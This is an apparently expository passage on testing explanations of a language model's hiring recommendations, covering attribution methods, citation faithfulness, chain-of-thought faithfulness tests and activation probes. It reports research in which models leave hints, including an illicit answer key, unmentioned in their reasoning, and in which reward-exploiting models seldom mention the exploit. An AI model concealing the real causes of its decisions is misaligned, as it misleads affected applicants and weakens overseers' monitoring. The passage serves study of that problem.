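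Shapley values take much more computation than leave-one-out. For a CV cut into 20 segments, leave-one-out needs 21 prompts, one with the full CV and 20 with one segment missing. Exact Shapley values need a prompt for each of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) subsets of the segments. At one second per prompt, that takes about twelve days for one applicant, or more than three years if the tester has to estimate each probability from 100 runs. In practice, people sample the orders at random. Two hundred random orders need at most about 3,800 prompts, but sampling adds some error to the resulting values.

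LIME, another common method, hides random groups of words, records the resulting probabilities and fits a simple model to them, with one weight per word. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, note that these weights need not add up to the model's output, and that LIME can give weight to a word that is absent. SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values, was designed to avoid both faults. But Palikhe and colleagues add that there is no settled way to remove a word from a sentence when computing SHAP values, and that the values depend on how this is done.

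### Gradients and attention maps

Someone with the model's weights can calculate the effect of a small change without rerunning every edited prompt. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input number changes slightly. The gradient for a token's list of numbers shows how sensitive the probability of "reject" is to that token, but only for tiny changes around the current prompt.

Integrated gradients extend the measurement. The method starts from a baseline input, such as one with every number set to zero, moves in a straight line to the real input and averages the gradient along the way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give a general definition, which for a single baseline *b* and an input *x* reduces to

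$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here *f* is the model's output, *j* is one input number, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input.

The second applicant's four probabilities fit the formula *f* = 0.2 + 0.3*g* + 0.1*p* + 0.2*gp*, where *g* is 1 if the gap is present and 0 if it is absent, and *p* is defined the same way for the postcode. The gradient for the gap is 0.3 + 0.2*p*. With both facts present, it is 0.5, the same as the leave-one-out value. Along the line from neither fact to both, *p* rises steadily from 0 to 1 and the gradient averages 0.4, the same as the Shapley value. A real model doesn't follow such a simple formula, and the points between the ends of the line correspond to no actual words. Bilodeau and colleagues also found, in experiments on tables and images, that the results depended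 heavily on the baseline and that there was no way to know in advance which baseline suited a task.

Attention maps show weights that the model computes anyway. Atakishiyev and colleagues give the calculation for a self-attention layer:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_q}}\right)V$$

The layer derives a query, a key and a value from each token, each of which is a list of numbers. *Q*, *K* and *V* contain these lists for all the tokens, and *d*<sub>q</sub> is the length of a query. The layer compares each token's query with the keys, and the softmax turns the results into weights that the layer uses to sum the values. An attention map displays these weights, for example by shading each word of a CV by its weight when the model produced "reject".

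Researchers disagree about whether such a map explains anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites two 2019 papers on opposite sides. Jain and Wallace showed that they could often swap a model's attention weights for very different ones and get nearly the same prediction, which suggests that the original weights did not determine it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that weights invented separately for each example do not amount to an alternative model. They also argued that a map could be a valid explanation without being the only one.

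The sceptics' case looks stronger for current language models than for the small networks in those papers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 sets of attention weights each, so one prompt produces 1,024 maps, and anyone who presents a single map has selected it from these. After the first layer, the numbers at the position of "gap" already contain information from other words. A token with a large weight can also contribute almost nothing, because its value may be close to zero. An attention map can reasonably suggest which words to edit, but the evidence comes from making the edit.

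Many image generators use a related mechanism called cross-attention. At each denoising step, every region of the picture receives a weighted mixture of the words in the prompt. Averaging one word's weights over the steps and layers gives a heat map that can be laid over the finished picture. For the prompt "a nurse holding a syringe", the map for "syringe" would probably cover the syringe and the map for "nurse" would cover the person. If that person is a woman, neither map would show why. A better way to test whether the word "nurse" has an effect is to generate many pairs of pictures, one from "nurse" and one from "hospital worker", with the same starting noise in each pair, and compare how many women each prompt produces.

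Gradient methods have reliability problems too. Barez and colleagues report that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some hardly respond to changes in the model's parameters. If an attribution map looks much the same after someone randomizes the network's weights, it cannot be describing what the network learned.

### Citations and the documents behind an answer

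Many products search a collection of documents and insert the most relevant passages into the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Recruiting software might insert the employer's hiring policy, and the model might then cite section 4 as the reason for rejecting an applicant. The retrieved passages are part of the prompt, so all the methods above apply to them.

A reader who opens the cited passage can check whether it supports the statement, but that support does not establish that the passage caused the statement. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement. A model may produce a statement from what it learned in training and then attach a passage that happens to agree.

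Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily a citation moves to a source that had nothing to do with the answer. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, a question and five retrieved passages, and required one citation per sentence. They copied four words from the model's answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked the question again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article was still in the prompt.

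The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of the cited sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Without the planted words, the rate was zero. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other groups had trained from the same base model by rewarding correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points.

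Comparing against an unaltered prompt was essential, because the citation rate alone could mislead. In another version of the test, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its output in 79% to 90% of cases after the planting, but it had cited it in 100% of cases before.

These rates measure how often a citation follows planted words, so they do not mean that one in seven ordinary citations is false. Khan and Bhuyan concede that a model told to answer only from the passages might reasonably cite one that now contains the words, and they had not checked by hand how often such a citation was reasonable. The results do show that a citation can depend on matching words, so the employer should not accept a cited policy as the reason for a rejection without testing it. The employer can remove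 section 4 and run the screening again. If the share of rejections hardly changes, the model did not need that section, though another passage with the same content may have taken its place.

### Signs that an edit has misled the tester

Editing a prompt can produce unusual input, which may itself change the output. A CV with a line of underscores resembles a damaged scan, and the model may score it lower just for that. One sign of this problem is a large effect from a word that should not matter, such as the "to" in the debate headline. Chance is unlikely to explain that result, because if the true rate were eight in ten, ten runs would produce at most one right-leaning story only about four times in a million. A tester can mask an irrelevant line, such as a hobby, to measure the effect of masking itself, and can try several natural rewordings instead of underscores.

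The effect of the applicant's employment gap is especially hard to test because her CV lists only two jobs and their dates, so there are no words about the gap to mask. Extending the first job by fourteen months closes the gap but also gives her fourteen more months of payroll experience. Starting that job fourteen months later as well keeps her experience at six years, but her career then begins later and she may seem younger. Each edit changes something besides the gap, but if both lower the probability of "reject" by about the same amount, the gap is the most likely cause.

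Facts that tend to occur together cause a similar problem. A postcode may carry much the same information as a school's name, so if the tester masks only one, the model can still use the other. The tester can detect this when masking either fact alone has a small effect but masking both has a large one, and can address it by reporting the two as a group. Ranking them can be arbitrary. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, argues that no ranking of strongly correlated features can at once reflect each model faithfully, stay the same when developers retrain the model, and rank every feature. It also finds that retraining reverses the order of two interchangeable features about half the time. These results concern overall rankings, mostly in models trained on tables, and do not apply directly to one prompt on a fixed language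 model, but they give the software maker a reason to repeat its tests when the model provider releases a new version.

Random sampling produces false explanations when the tester uses too few runs. Suppose the software maker applies PCE-1 to the first applicant with ten runs per edit and a threshold of five rejections in ten. Masking a sentence that has no effect leaves the probability of rejection at 0.67, but four or fewer rejections will still occur about 7% of the time. With 20 such sentences, there is a 78% chance that at least one will look like an explanation. The tester can detect this problem by repeating the test and checking whether the explanation changes. The smaller the effect, the more runs the tester needs. About 50 runs of each version are enough to show clearly that closing the gap matters. The effect of the second payroll system is only the difference between 0.67 and 0.65,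 and the tester would need about 4,500 runs of each version for that difference to be even twice its standard error.

Long outputs make it unclear what the tester should measure. The probability of one exact assessment is minuscule, and almost any edit to the prompt changes it, often because the wording changes while the recommendation stays the same. Measuring only the probability of the final word can hide an edit's effect. Suppose the model has already written that the applicant's career break raises concerns. If the tester removes the break from the CV but keeps that sentence in the assessment, "reject" may remain likely and the break will seem unimportant. If the model rewrites the assessment from the edited CV, the sentence disappears and the probability of "reject" falls. A large difference between these two results suggests that the break affects the recommendation through the model's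 own earlier words. The second result is the relevant one for the applicant, because a different CV would have led to a different assessment from the start.

### What feature attribution provably cannot establish

Some problems with attributions remain even after careful testing. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if it scores each feature as if that feature were alone whenever the model adds up separate effects of its features.

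Suppose someone has only the attributions and wants to know how the model behaves near the present input, for example whether shortening the gap from fourteen months to twelve would raise or lower the output. The theorem concerns two success rates, each measured on the model for which the person does worst: how often they correctly detect one behaviour, called sensitivity, and how often they correctly recognise the other, called specificity. It states that

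$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves one half on each, which is the best the formula allows. The proof shows that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, there is a model that has both. An attribution value of zero is therefore compatible with a model whose output changes strongly with the feature, and a positive value is compatible with one whose output falls as the feature increases.

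The theorem assumes that the feature can vary over a range and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood being asked about. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, a condition that neural networks of moderate size meet. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would extend to features with a limited number of values, if there are more than a few. The theorem does not directly cover a sentence that is either present or absent.

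A worst-case theorem does not show how the methods perform on ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images. They tested no language models, so the size of the problem in those models is unknown.

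Even with only two facts, each either present or absent, removing a fact with a positive score can make the output more likely. Suppose the probability of "reject" is 0.2 with neither fact, 0.8 with either one alone and 0.7 with both. Each fact then has a Shapley value of 0.25, but removing just one raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.8, so an applicant who left out one fact because of its positive score would be more likely to be rejected.

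Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. For a model with ten features whose output changes no faster than its inputs, this method needs about 20,000 evaluations to guarantee that it detects, more than 90% of the time, whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%. The applicant's question is much narrower. She is asking about one change to one CV, so the software maker can run both versions repeatedly and count the outcomes of each.

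## Asking the model to explain itself

Instead of running the experiments, the employer could ask the language model why it rejected the applicant. The model would give a fluent answer within seconds, and the answer might be right. Its value as evidence depends partly on whether the model wrote it before or after the recommendation.

Suppose the employer sends the CV and the finished assessment back to the model and asks for the reason. The reply is at best a report on the decision, because it comes after "reject" and cannot have caused it. The model computes the reply from the text in the prompt, and another reader with the same documents could write something similar. The model's one possible advantage over that reader is that the same weights produced the recommendation, so whatever made "reject" likely may also affect its explanation. If the provider has replaced the model in the meantime,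 the explanation comes from a different model.

A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long ones, usually in a separate block before the visible reply, though some providers withhold that block for commercial reasons. Since every token depends on the tokens before it, a chain of thought can be one of the causes of the answer. *CASE* (2026) describes two ways to check whether the chain affected the answer. The first replaces the whole chain with dots and counts how often the answer changes. The second cuts the chain off after each sentence and asks for the answer at that point. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, it did not need the rest.

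The paragraph above the payroll applicant's recommendation is a short chain of thought. If the software maker replaces it with dots and "reject" stays just as likely, the paragraph contributed little. If "reject" becomes much less likely, the paragraph affected the recommendation, but it may still leave out the employment gap. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal faithfulness (the answer depends on the text) from explanatory faithfulness (the text reflects what drove the answer). The applicant needs explanatory faithfulness, and researchers have three main tests for it.

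### Planting a hint

The hint test creates a cause that the tester knows about and then looks for it in the explanation.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

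Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young then repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, using 498 exam questions and 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the cases he scored, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate depended heavily on the hint. It was 35.5% for a line claiming that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, 53.9% for the professor, and 79.4% for an answer key supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. Model size made almost no difference.

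The table gives the rates for some of these models. In the first column, a chain counts as acknowledging the hint if it contains certain key phrases, and a panel of three language models judged the remaining chains. For the second column, a single language model judged whether the answer depended on the hint.

| Model | Key phrases, then panel | Single judge | Anthropic's 2025 test |
|---|---|---|---|
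| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% | |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% | |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% | |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% | |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | | 25% |

DeepSeek-R1 has three very different rates. Young attributes the gap between his results and Anthropic's figure to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. His own two columns are based on the same transcripts, so they can differ only because of the scoring. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) finds that the scoring method can reverse the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 by one method and seventh by the other.

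Most of the disagreement comes from the professor hint, where the rates are 97.3% and 53.9%. A chain of thought might mention the professor's opinion but present only other reasons for choosing B. The stricter count is the relevant one for someone contesting a decision. If an employment gap caused an applicant's rejection, she would not learn that from an assessment that lists the gap among the facts of her CV but gives her lack of experience with a second payroll system as the reason.

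The software maker already knows from its reruns that closing the gap lowers the probability of "reject" from 0.67 to 0.30. It therefore doesn't need to plant anything in her case and can go straight to the last step, counting how many of the assessments give the gap as a reason.

A tester can ask the model directly whether the gap mattered, but the answer may be unreliable. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that models acknowledged hints unprompted in 20.7% of 1,908 trials, but confirmed in 99.4% that they had detected the hint when asked a follow-up question. The second figure doesn't show that the models used the hints, because a model can detect a hint without using it, and a leading question encourages a yes. A tester who asks about the gap should also ask about a fact that the reruns have shown to be irrelevant, such as her hobby. If the model agrees that the hobby mattered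 too, its agreement about the gap is not evidence that the gap mattered.

### Comparing real effects with stated ones

A planted hint tests one artificial factor, but Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a test for the facts already in the prompt, which they call concepts. In their opening example, which is close to recruitment, they asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of runs. The explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

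The full method has four steps. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and writes versions that each change or remove one concept. The tester runs the original and each edited version 50 times. The tester measures each concept's real effect by how much the distribution of answers changes, and its stated effect by the share of explanations that present it as an influence. Finally, the tester correlates the two effects across all the concepts.

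For a concept *C* in a question *x*, the real effect is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}'|}\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}'}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big)$$

Here 𝒞′ is the set of alternative values for the concept, *P*(*Y* | *x*) is the distribution of the model's answers to the original question, and *x*<sub>c→c′</sub> is the question after the edit. *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. To calculate it, the tester multiplies each new probability by the natural logarithm of its ratio to the old one and adds the results.

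For the payroll applicant, counting only "reject" and "not reject", closing the gap has an effect of 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.67) + 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.33), or about 0.29. Adding a second payroll system has an effect of about 0.0009. Suppose the assessments cite the missing payroll system as the reason in 90 runs out of 100 and the gap in 5. The correlation between the stated and real effects is then negative. It would be 1 for a model whose explanations cited each concept in proportion to its effect.

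Matton and colleagues tested three models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 30 ambiguous questions designed to expose social bias and 30 medical exam questions. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 on the bias questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On the medical questions, the scores fell to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The ranking of the models is uncertain because there were so few questions. The 90% interval for GPT-4o on the bias questions, for example, runs from 0.24 to 0.86. All three models are also now old.

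The individual cases are more useful than the averages. One medical question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer, but none of the model's explanations mentioned it. They all mentioned her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of that effect. One of the bias questions asked which of two men, one rich and one low-income, was generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that they could not tell, and the GPT models gave the question's ambiguity as their reason. When the testers removed the men's incomes, both GPT models often picked one of the men, although the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had made the models decline to answer when a social group was mentioned, which the explanations left out.

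A single score can hide differences that matter to the people affected. GPT-3.5 scored highest on the bias questions, but its omissions more often concealed social bias, while GPT-4o's more often concealed the effect of safety training. The test also has trouble with correlated concepts, such as the applicant's employment gap and length of experience.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from what an explanation is for. If it reveals how a model decides, someone who reads it should be better at predicting what the model will do with similar inputs. Their test works as follows:

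1. A model answers a question, such as whether a described employee is likely to leave the company soon, and explains its answer.
2. The testers pick a similar case from the same dataset, differing in at most two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first question and answer and predicts how the first model will answer the similar case.
4. The predictor tries again, this time with the explanation.
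5. The first model answers the similar case, and the testers check both predictions.

They report the gain as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the predictor's accuracy rises from 60% without the explanation to 75% with it, the explanation has closed 15 of the 40 percentage points between the predictor and perfect accuracy, for a score of 37.5%. A score of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it misled the predictor.

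Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, using five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%, equivalent to accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The conclusion held when they used chains of thought instead of the explanations meant for users.

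Most of this gain does not depend on a model's knowledge of itself. When the testers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the predictors did nearly as well. The GPT-5 models' own explanations scored 35.9% and the substitutes 31.7%. For the Gemma 3 models, the figures were 35.0% and 33.2%. The substitutes therefore provided around nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining difference, roughly two to four percentage points, is statistically significant in all five model families, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack.

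The test also found explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer. These made up about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the larger ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the testers swapped the genders, it swerved.

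The employer's letter about a second payroll system would do badly here, because a reader who believed it would expect a CV with two payroll systems and the same gap to do much better, but the improvement in the reruns was only two percentage points.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

Some studies find that models leave out the causes of their answers, and others find that their explanations are informative. Both can be true of the same model. Suppose the model's screening depends on five facts and its assessments always name four of them. Someone who reads the assessments will correctly predict the effect of changing any of those four, so the explanations score well on the prediction test. If the fifth fact is a planted hint, the same explanations score zero on the hint test. The scores differ because the prediction test averages over ordinary changes, while the hint test includes only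 cases in which one particular factor decided the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, compared the hint test with other tests on the same chains of thought. On three small models, the hint test marked at least 80% of the chains as unfaithful. Replacing those chains with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting, so the model had been relying on chains that the hint test marked as unfaithful. They also found that a hint can influence the answer through the chain without being mentioned in it. In a recruiting assessment, for example, an employment gap could lead the model to write "limited recent experience", and that remark could lead it to "reject", without the word "gap" appearing anywhere.

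They conclude that many of these chains are incomplete, which they distinguish from unfaithful. A short text must leave out most of what happens in a large network. As evidence, they generated 128 chains per question and estimated from them the chance that at least one chain would mention the hint in a given number of attempts, up to 32. With 16 attempts and the professor hint, this chance approached 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made almost no difference for hints placed in metadata or marked with black squares.

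The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations is sound for researchers studying how models reason, but it doesn't help the applicant much. She receives one assessment, not sixteen, and it misleads her if it omits the fact that decided her case.

No independent standard settles which test is right. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that nobody has the ground truth about a model's underlying reasoning, so every existing measure is a proxy. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight such measures and argues that nobody has fully specified the relation "faithfulness" refers to. Anyone who quotes a faithfulness score therefore needs to give the test, the scoring method and the kind of factor the test covered. For a contested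 rejection, a concept test on the facts in dispute is the best choice, because it measures whether the explanations name the fact that changed this result.

### How much the reasoning text reveals, and what training does to it

People who use a reasoning model usually read its final reply, which leaves out far more than the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer:

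| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final reply | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final reply only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In Young's tests, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final replies. These figures are approximate because he counted keywords, and the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, which gave them little reason to discuss anything else in the reply. Even so, an employer that wants to know what influenced a recommendation should ask the software maker to store the reasoning text, if the provider supplies it, because it is more informative than the assessment the recruiter reads.

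A text is legible if a person can follow it, and length alone can prevent that. On the exam questions, the typical reasoning text ranged from 827 tokens for the briefest model to 3,818 for the wordiest. At the higher figure, 400 job applications would generate about 1.5 million tokens of reasoning. Longer reasoning was not necessarily more faithful, as one of the most faithful models in Young's tests was also one of the briefest.

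Developers have had difficulty measuring this. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the technical report on that model, as saying the company had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". One reason Mayne and colleagues give is that planted hints sway newer models less often, which leaves few cases to score. Results for one model also do not carry over to the next. The two DeepSeek models in Young's tests differ by 15 percentage points. A software maker that switches to a new model should therefore ask the provider for results on that version.

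Even well-intentioned training can make a model's reasoning text less informative. Suppose a provider wants to stop its model from penalising career breaks, and lowers the model's reward in training whenever the reasoning cites one. The model could earn a higher reward either by no longer giving weight to career breaks or by continuing to do so without writing about them. The reward depends only on the text, so it does not favour the first change over the second. Before this training, a chain of thought that did not mention a career break was some evidence that the break had not mattered. Afterwards it is much weaker evidence, and the provider has lost a way to check whether the training worked.

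Rewarding only correct answers, and not the reasoning text, avoids that pressure but does not make the text complete. According to Young, Anthropic found that this kind of training made models acknowledge hints only modestly more often before the improvement levelled off. When the training instead taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time. Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that reasoning text can be useful for monitoring a model if it correlates with the behaviour people worry about, even if it doesn't mirror the computation.

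### Training a model to name what influenced it

Cheah and colleagues tried rewarding a model for explanations that matched a measured effect. They inserted either a random word or an opinion into a question. In their example, "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" became "Jordan *secretly* stayed late", and the model's answer about the motive might switch from helpfulness to taking credit. An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. The insertion changed the answer in half of the training cases, so a model would gain nothing by always mentioning it or never mentioning it.

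They measured success by the correlation between influence and mention across a whole dataset, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. With training, the correlation for random words inserted in the test data rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. For inserted opinions, such as a line stating that the user's teacher believes the answer is A, the trained models reached 0.664 and 0.607. The skill carried over to new datasets but barely transferred between random words and opinions. The highest correlation in such a transfer was 0.178, for Llama trained on random words and tested on opinions.

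A second experiment separates noticing an influence from disclosing it. The researchers trained copies of the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The copies became fairly accurate, but when asked for an explanation, they still tended to write that the word had made no difference.

These results need some caution, partly because the paper gives the same scores for opinions, 0.664 and 0.607, under both training methods. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so the figures should be checked. The researchers also labelled insertions as influential or not before training and did not update those labels as the models changed, so some of the improvement may come from the models' decisions drifting towards the old labels. The trained models wrote shorter explanations, especially when they judged an insertion to be irrelevant, and a shorter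 text is less likely to mention something it shouldn't. The reward covers only the inserted word or opinion, so it would not train a recruiting model to disclose an employment gap. A developer would have to include that fact, and every other one it wants disclosed, in the training.

### Whether explanations differ between groups

An employer could make the same decision about two applicants but explain it better to one of them. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, wrote 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments, each in two versions that differed only in a demographic signal such as the person's name. Each prompt stated the decision and asked the model to justify it. Five models produced 400 pairs of explanations, which software compared for length, number of distinct reasons, tone, hedging, reading difficulty and other features.

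Veldanda reports significant differences on all eight of his measures, with effect sizes from 0.46 to 0.86, which range from small to large by the usual convention. Pairs differed by 30 words on average, with a median of 13.5. Qwen3 32B was the least consistent, with an average difference of 74 words, compared with about 13 for Llama 3.3 70B.

The main result is weaker than it looks because it rests on absolute differences. If one explanation has 110 words and the other 100, the difference counts as 10 whichever group got the longer text. Any two texts that are not identical differ by more than zero, so the test would probably find a "significant disparity" even between two applicants from the same group, a comparison the paper does not report. The paper does report the direction of 25 differences. Four are significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Explanations for women were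 on average 17 words longer than those for men and gave more reasons. Explanations for Muslim applicants gave fewer reasons and were harder to read than those for Christian applicants, but only eight scenarios concerned religion. No human readers judged whether any of the explanations were worse.

Telling the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations, had no significant effect on length, tone, hedging or reading difficulty in the two models Veldanda tried. An employer that relies on such an instruction should therefore check that it works. It can submit the same rejected CV under many names, then compare how much the explanations differ between groups with how much they differ among names from the same group. Only a clearly larger difference between groups would suggest unequal treatment.

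The prompts dictated the decision, so these explanations justify choices that the models never made, and the study can't show whether one group receives less faithful reasons than another. Mayne and colleagues addressed that question more directly with a test on income prediction, in which changing a person's race, sex or age did not make a misleading explanation more likely, while changing education or occupation did. That is mildly encouraging, but the nurse example shows that explanations can omit gender completely even when gender decides the answer. An employer would have to run the concept test on its own software, with its own job advertisements, to find out whether the explanations are more like those in the income test or the nurse example.

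## Reading the model's internal computation

The tests described so far either change the prompt or examine the text the model writes. Someone with the model's weights can also look at its activations, the numbers it computes while turning the prompt into text. For each token, a language model keeps a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer computes new numbers from this list and adds them to it, so the list is a running total. Researchers call it the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score for each possible next token.

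Every edit that closes the gap on the payroll applicant's CV also changes her experience or her apparent age. An experimenter who edits the model's activations instead could in principle weaken its representation of the gap without changing its representation of her experience.

Most of these methods need direct access to weights and activations, as Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. Unless the recruiting software runs on an open-weight model, the employer and the software maker have to trust the result the model provider reports.

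### Probes show what information is present

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact about the input from the model's activations. Suppose the model provider collects 2,000 CVs, half of them with an employment gap, and saves one layer's activations at the end of each CV. It then fits a probe of the form

$$p(\text{gap}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* contains one weight for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. If it correctly classifies 95% of the CVs that the provider kept out of the probe's training, the activations contain information about gaps.

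Some of that accuracy could come from the probe's own capacity to learn. A common control is to train an identical probe on arbitrary labels, for example by assigning each employer named in the CVs to group A or group B at random. If the second probe does nearly as well on new CVs, the first one's accuracy is weak evidence that the model itself represents gaps.

Even a well-controlled probe does not establish that the model uses the information the probe detects. According to Barez and colleagues, research on probes between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations, from sentence length to grammatical categories, but researchers still have to be careful about what such findings prove. A model may represent parental leave because doing so helped it predict text in training, without using that information in a hiring recommendation. A regulator who learned that a probe could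 predict applicants' gender from a screening model's activations would not yet have evidence of discrimination.

Testing for use requires a causal intervention, which means changing the activations during a run and observing the output. The provider can remove the direction that the probe reads and let the remaining layers continue:

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

If *h* is (3, 4) and *w* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), which removes the part the probe reads and leaves the rest unchanged. If this lowers the probability of "reject" from 0.67 to about 0.30, the same fall as in the reruns with an edited CV, the gap very likely contributed to the rejection. The provider should also remove parts of the same size along random directions, since any disturbance might change the output. An unchanged probability is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in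 a second direction.

### Sparse autoencoders look for concepts nobody has named

A probe can only find a concept for which someone has already collected examples. Researchers can look for other concepts by examining single neurons, and early researchers found neurons that tracked quotation marks or brackets, but most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many neurons.

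Suppose a layer had two neurons and represented three concepts as directions: "career break" as (1, 0), "payroll" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "Spanish" as (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's value changes with all three concepts, so it has no single meaning. Each concept can instead be read by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction. When only "career break" is active, this gives 1 for "career break" and −0.5 for each of the others, so discarding negative values leaves the right concept. When "career break" and "payroll" are both active, the results are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active concept appears at half its strength. This therefore works well only if few concepts are active at once.

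A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from a large number of recorded activations. Its encoder turns the activations *h* into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

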